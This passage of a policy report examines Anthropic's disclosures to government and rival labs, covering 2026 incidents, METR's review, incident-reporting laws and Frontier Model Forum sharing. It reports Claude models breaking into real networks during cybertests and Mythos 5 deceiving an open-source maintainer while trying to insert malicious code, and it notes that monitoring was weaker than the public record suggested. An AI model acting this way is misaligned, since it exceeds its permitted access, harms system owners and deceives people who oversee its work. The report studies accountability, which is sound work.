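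Much of the coverage also called AISI's lack of pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 a first. ITPro wrote that the institute had never before been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models, and gave as an example its access to Mythos 5 "in April", which was in fact Mythos Preview. The claim is doubtful for the institute's whole history. MLex called the sharing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rare, which suggests that AISI had not routinely received earlier models, and Claude 3, a major release, appears to have gone out without its tests. The record better supports a narrower claim, that Mythos 5.1 is the first known case since mid-2024 in which Anthropic kept its most capable new model from AISI until after launch.

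### What Anthropic disclosed about the 2026 incidents

Anthropic had not promised the incident reports that the UK government asked for in 2023, but by 2026 it had serious incidents to disclose.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. On 9 September it published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which by then covered four incidents. The models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be closed. Anthropic wrote that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to real networks. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at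 concealment.

Another incident came to light through the British institute, AISI, which had been testing Mythos 5 in July with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. AISI (2026) recounts that, in the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. The institute published a report on 4 August. According to Ticong, AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic acknowledged the episode in August and published this fuller account on 23 October, alongside AISI's investigation.

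Anthropic's disclosures were prompt enough to affect its other documents. In the Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and gave the incidents as the reason. It also published unflattering results from a simulation based on such incidents, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the test does not predict behaviour in real use.

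These dates show when the public learned of the incidents. In the AISI case, a government body knew before the public did because it was running the test. For the other four, no public record has turned up showing which authorities Anthropic informed or how soon.

### What METR saw in the unpublished material

Anthropic redacts the risk reports it publishes, and the August 2026 edition has a section, "Redaction scope and transparency", on what Anthropic redacts. METR reviewed the part of the report on misaligned models and had access to some material that the public could not see. METR published its conclusions on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

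METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

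This is unusually direct evidence of the gap between public and private disclosure. Some redactions are legitimate, since details of failed monitoring could help someone evade it, but these omissions made Anthropic's safeguards look better to the public than to a reader with fuller access. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outside critic see the material and publish a harsh verdict. However, METR is a private body, and no public statement has turned up showing whether AISI or CAISI saw the same examples.

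### What the law now requires

Some of what the UK government could only request in 2023 has since become compulsory elsewhere. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly, to include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside tests designed to provoke the deception. The 2026 break-ins injured nobody as far as is known, so the reporting requirement may well not have covered them. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic filed one.

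New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November article in The Paypers, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must then report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

The EU has the strongest powers over testing. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic lists among the rules covered by its compliance framework, also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues complain that it does not specify what this means in practice. The 2026 incidents may be the first real test of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on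 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

The main US federal addition is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check what a company tells the government, which neither a model card nor a notice clause allows. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the reported commitments give AISI no right to see a model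 before release.

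## What Anthropic shared with other AI developers

The UK government had also wanted developers to share information with each other. Anthropic's 2023 paragraph did not address this, but the company had made three relevant commitments elsewhere: a trial process for disclosing risks to other labs, a pledge to the White House, and membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Public evidence shows that the largest American developers have built a private channel for safety information, and the Forum says they use it. Much less is publicly known about what Anthropic has contributed.

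### The pilot and the White House pledge

The pilot was the "responsible disclosure process" that Anthropic described in the vulnerabilities section of its submission, where it wrote that the White House commitments had highlighted the importance of such a process. No later account of the pilot has turned up, so it is unclear which labs took part, what they told one another, or how it ended. The Forum took up much the same task and may have absorbed the pilot, but no public statement confirming this has been found.

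Anthropic and six other companies had agreed in July 2023 to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards (quoted in Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.

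Under this wording, a company can "work toward" sharing for years without sharing much, and Anthropic met the promise about a forum by co-founding one. But the pledge is probably still in effect. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version a second group of companies accepted that September, the commitments last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. The new state laws in California and New York cover published safety frameworks and reports to the authorities, so they do not replace a promise to share information with competitors.

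### How the Forum's agreement works

The Forum had a mandate to build a secure channel for safety information from its launch in July 2023, but needed about 20 months to reach an agreement. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed one. The members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

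- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share details of the likely attackers, their methods and the technical signs of an attack.
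- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine, including threat detection, model testing, safety research and better safeguards. For example, if OpenAI shared a jailbreak it had found, Anthropic could use it to test Claude or to create training examples that teach Claude to resist it, but not to make unrelated improvements to Claude as a product.

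The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's public descriptions of it include no deadline, minimum amount of sharing or penalty for withholding a finding. The Forum deliberately kept its scope narrow to concentrate on serious risks to national security and public safety, so many ordinary lessons about bias or privacy would fall outside it. Non-members such as xAI do not receive the information. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, which would matter because a jailbreak that works on a member's model may also work on a non-member's.

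### Why sharing differs from incident reporting

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of exchange from formal incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and is meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting starts when an event meets a set definition, and the company then notifies an authority, usually because a law or an order requires it.

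The Forum argues that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels. It also warns that companies would share less through these channels if taking part could trigger a legal duty to report. This is a reasonable concern, but the UK government had wanted the authorities to hear about near misses too. Under the Forum's approach, a company could warn five competitors about a near miss without any official finding out. The Forum represents companies that would have to file incident reports, so it has an interest in keeping the definition of a reportable incident narrow. It says it is exploring ways to share information with governments, but the pilot it described in May 2026 was only among its members.

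The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems seem to fit the Forum's categories, since they involved both cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Anthropic published accounts that any developer could read. No public record was found showing whether it also warned the Forum's other members privately or gave them details it left out of those accounts.

### Exchanges on the public record

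One early exchange concerned jailbreaks. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it had arranged briefings on members' publications, including Anthropic's findings on several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, and had helped notify researchers at other firms. The findings were clearly about safety, but Anthropic also published them, so competitors could have read them anyway. A private notice is most useful if it arrives before publication and gives other companies time to fix the problem, and the Forum did not say whether this one did.

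Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models in the summer of 2025, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. This is better evidence than a general statement that companies cooperate, because both companies confirmed the exchange and outsiders can read the results. But the arrangement was between two companies, so it does not show how much either shared through the Forum.

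The Frontier Model Forum's evidence of later exchanges is less specific. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update about a year after the agreement, the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum did not say which companies supplied the material or how much they supplied, so it is unclear how much Anthropic contributed.

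In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This exchange reportedly had a more commercial purpose, which was to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy the companies' models in breach of their terms of service. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Later coverage repeated Bloomberg's account and so does not independently confirm it.

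The companies had commercial and security reasons to cooperate. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that the companies also worried about national security. That worry has some basis, because a copy could reproduce a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Still, a company would have good reason to stop competitors from copying its product even if the copies were safe.

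It is also unclear whether the companies exchanged this information under the 2025 agreement. The Forum does not name distillation in its published categories or permitted uses, though some attempts at it could count as unauthorised access. If the agreement applies, companies may use the information only for safety and security. The distillation reports therefore show that the Forum is useful to its members, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic kept its promise to share safety information.

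Anthropic's own contracts have sometimes restricted sharing. Under Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Non-disclosure agreements had prevented participants from sharing information about serious vulnerabilities found through the programme, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). After Gottheimer wrote to the company, Anthropic announced exceptions that would let them share such findings responsibly. The flaws were in ordinary software, not in Claude, so the case falls outside the promises about AI risks. But it shows that Anthropic's restrictions could delay useful warnings and that outside pressure could change those restrictions.

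### What the White House scorecard measured

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies had kept the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. All four authors settled the rest together. Anthropic scored 80%, behind OpenAI at 83% and above the average of 53%.

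Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI received all four points for information sharing. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing with government, which Anthropic received for giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum.

The other two points were for sharing information with companies and for belonging to a forum that circulates information about risks. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic both because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They cited no specific exchange by Anthropic, although their rubric required companies to share information they had not made public. Their evidence also ended three months before the Forum announced its agreement. A member could have earned both points without sending a competitor an unpublished finding, so the full marks show little about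 what Anthropic shared with other developers.

The scoring can also understate how much a company shared. Except on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof that they were keeping the commitments, so a company that shared a great deal in private could still score zero. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies regularly and publicly report what they had done to meet each commitment. They praised Anthropic for a web page that already matched its commitments to its actions.

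In March 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from that page, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The missing text included the promise to share information across the industry about managing AI risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied, "This isn't a change in substance." He said the company still followed the commitments and was working on a fix.

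Anthropic later relisted the White House commitments among its voluntary commitments, in a version of its Transparency Hub dated 28 August 2025. However, the Hub's section on information sharing cited the G7 code and two pledges from Seoul as the related commitments, but not the White House one. The earlier removal looks more like poor record-keeping than a broken promise, but it made the pledge harder for outsiders to follow.

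### What companies could publish without exposing secrets

The Forum has publicly announced its channel, named the members and described the rules, but the information that passes through it is confidential. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed the agreement and found that "Details on implementation and use are unclear". The Forum has since said that the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but has given no figures. In the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic mentions its membership and the Forum's plan to expand, but does not describe any exchanges of information.

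Developers have good reasons to keep the details private. A published jailbreak helps attackers until every affected company has fixed it, and test prompts about biological weapons could be dangerous in themselves. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies will stop sharing if they fear it could lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum's members are rivals, so under competition law they must avoid exchanging information that could help them restrict competition. Anthropic may also need another company's permission to disclose what the two have shared.

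These reasons justify secrecy about the content of a warning much more than secrecy about the number of warnings. Each year, the Forum could publish:

- how many items members shared in each of the three categories, and how many members contributed
- the typical time between finding a serious flaw and warning the other members
- how many warnings led a recipient to change a model or safeguard
- how many items concerned distillation, which would help outsiders separate safety work from commercial protection
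- how many items members also passed to a government

Anthropic could publish totals for the items it sends to and receives from other AI developers. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic already publishes similar figures on misuse, covering banned accounts, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material and law enforcement requests.

Because the Forum has only six members, readers might work out which company had found a serious vulnerability if the Forum reported just one in a quarter. Publishing annual figures after a delay, with very small numbers grouped together, would reduce this risk. Companies could also inflate a count by sending one another trivial findings, so the number of warnings that led to a fix would be more informative than the number sent. An independent auditor could check both numbers against the confidential records.
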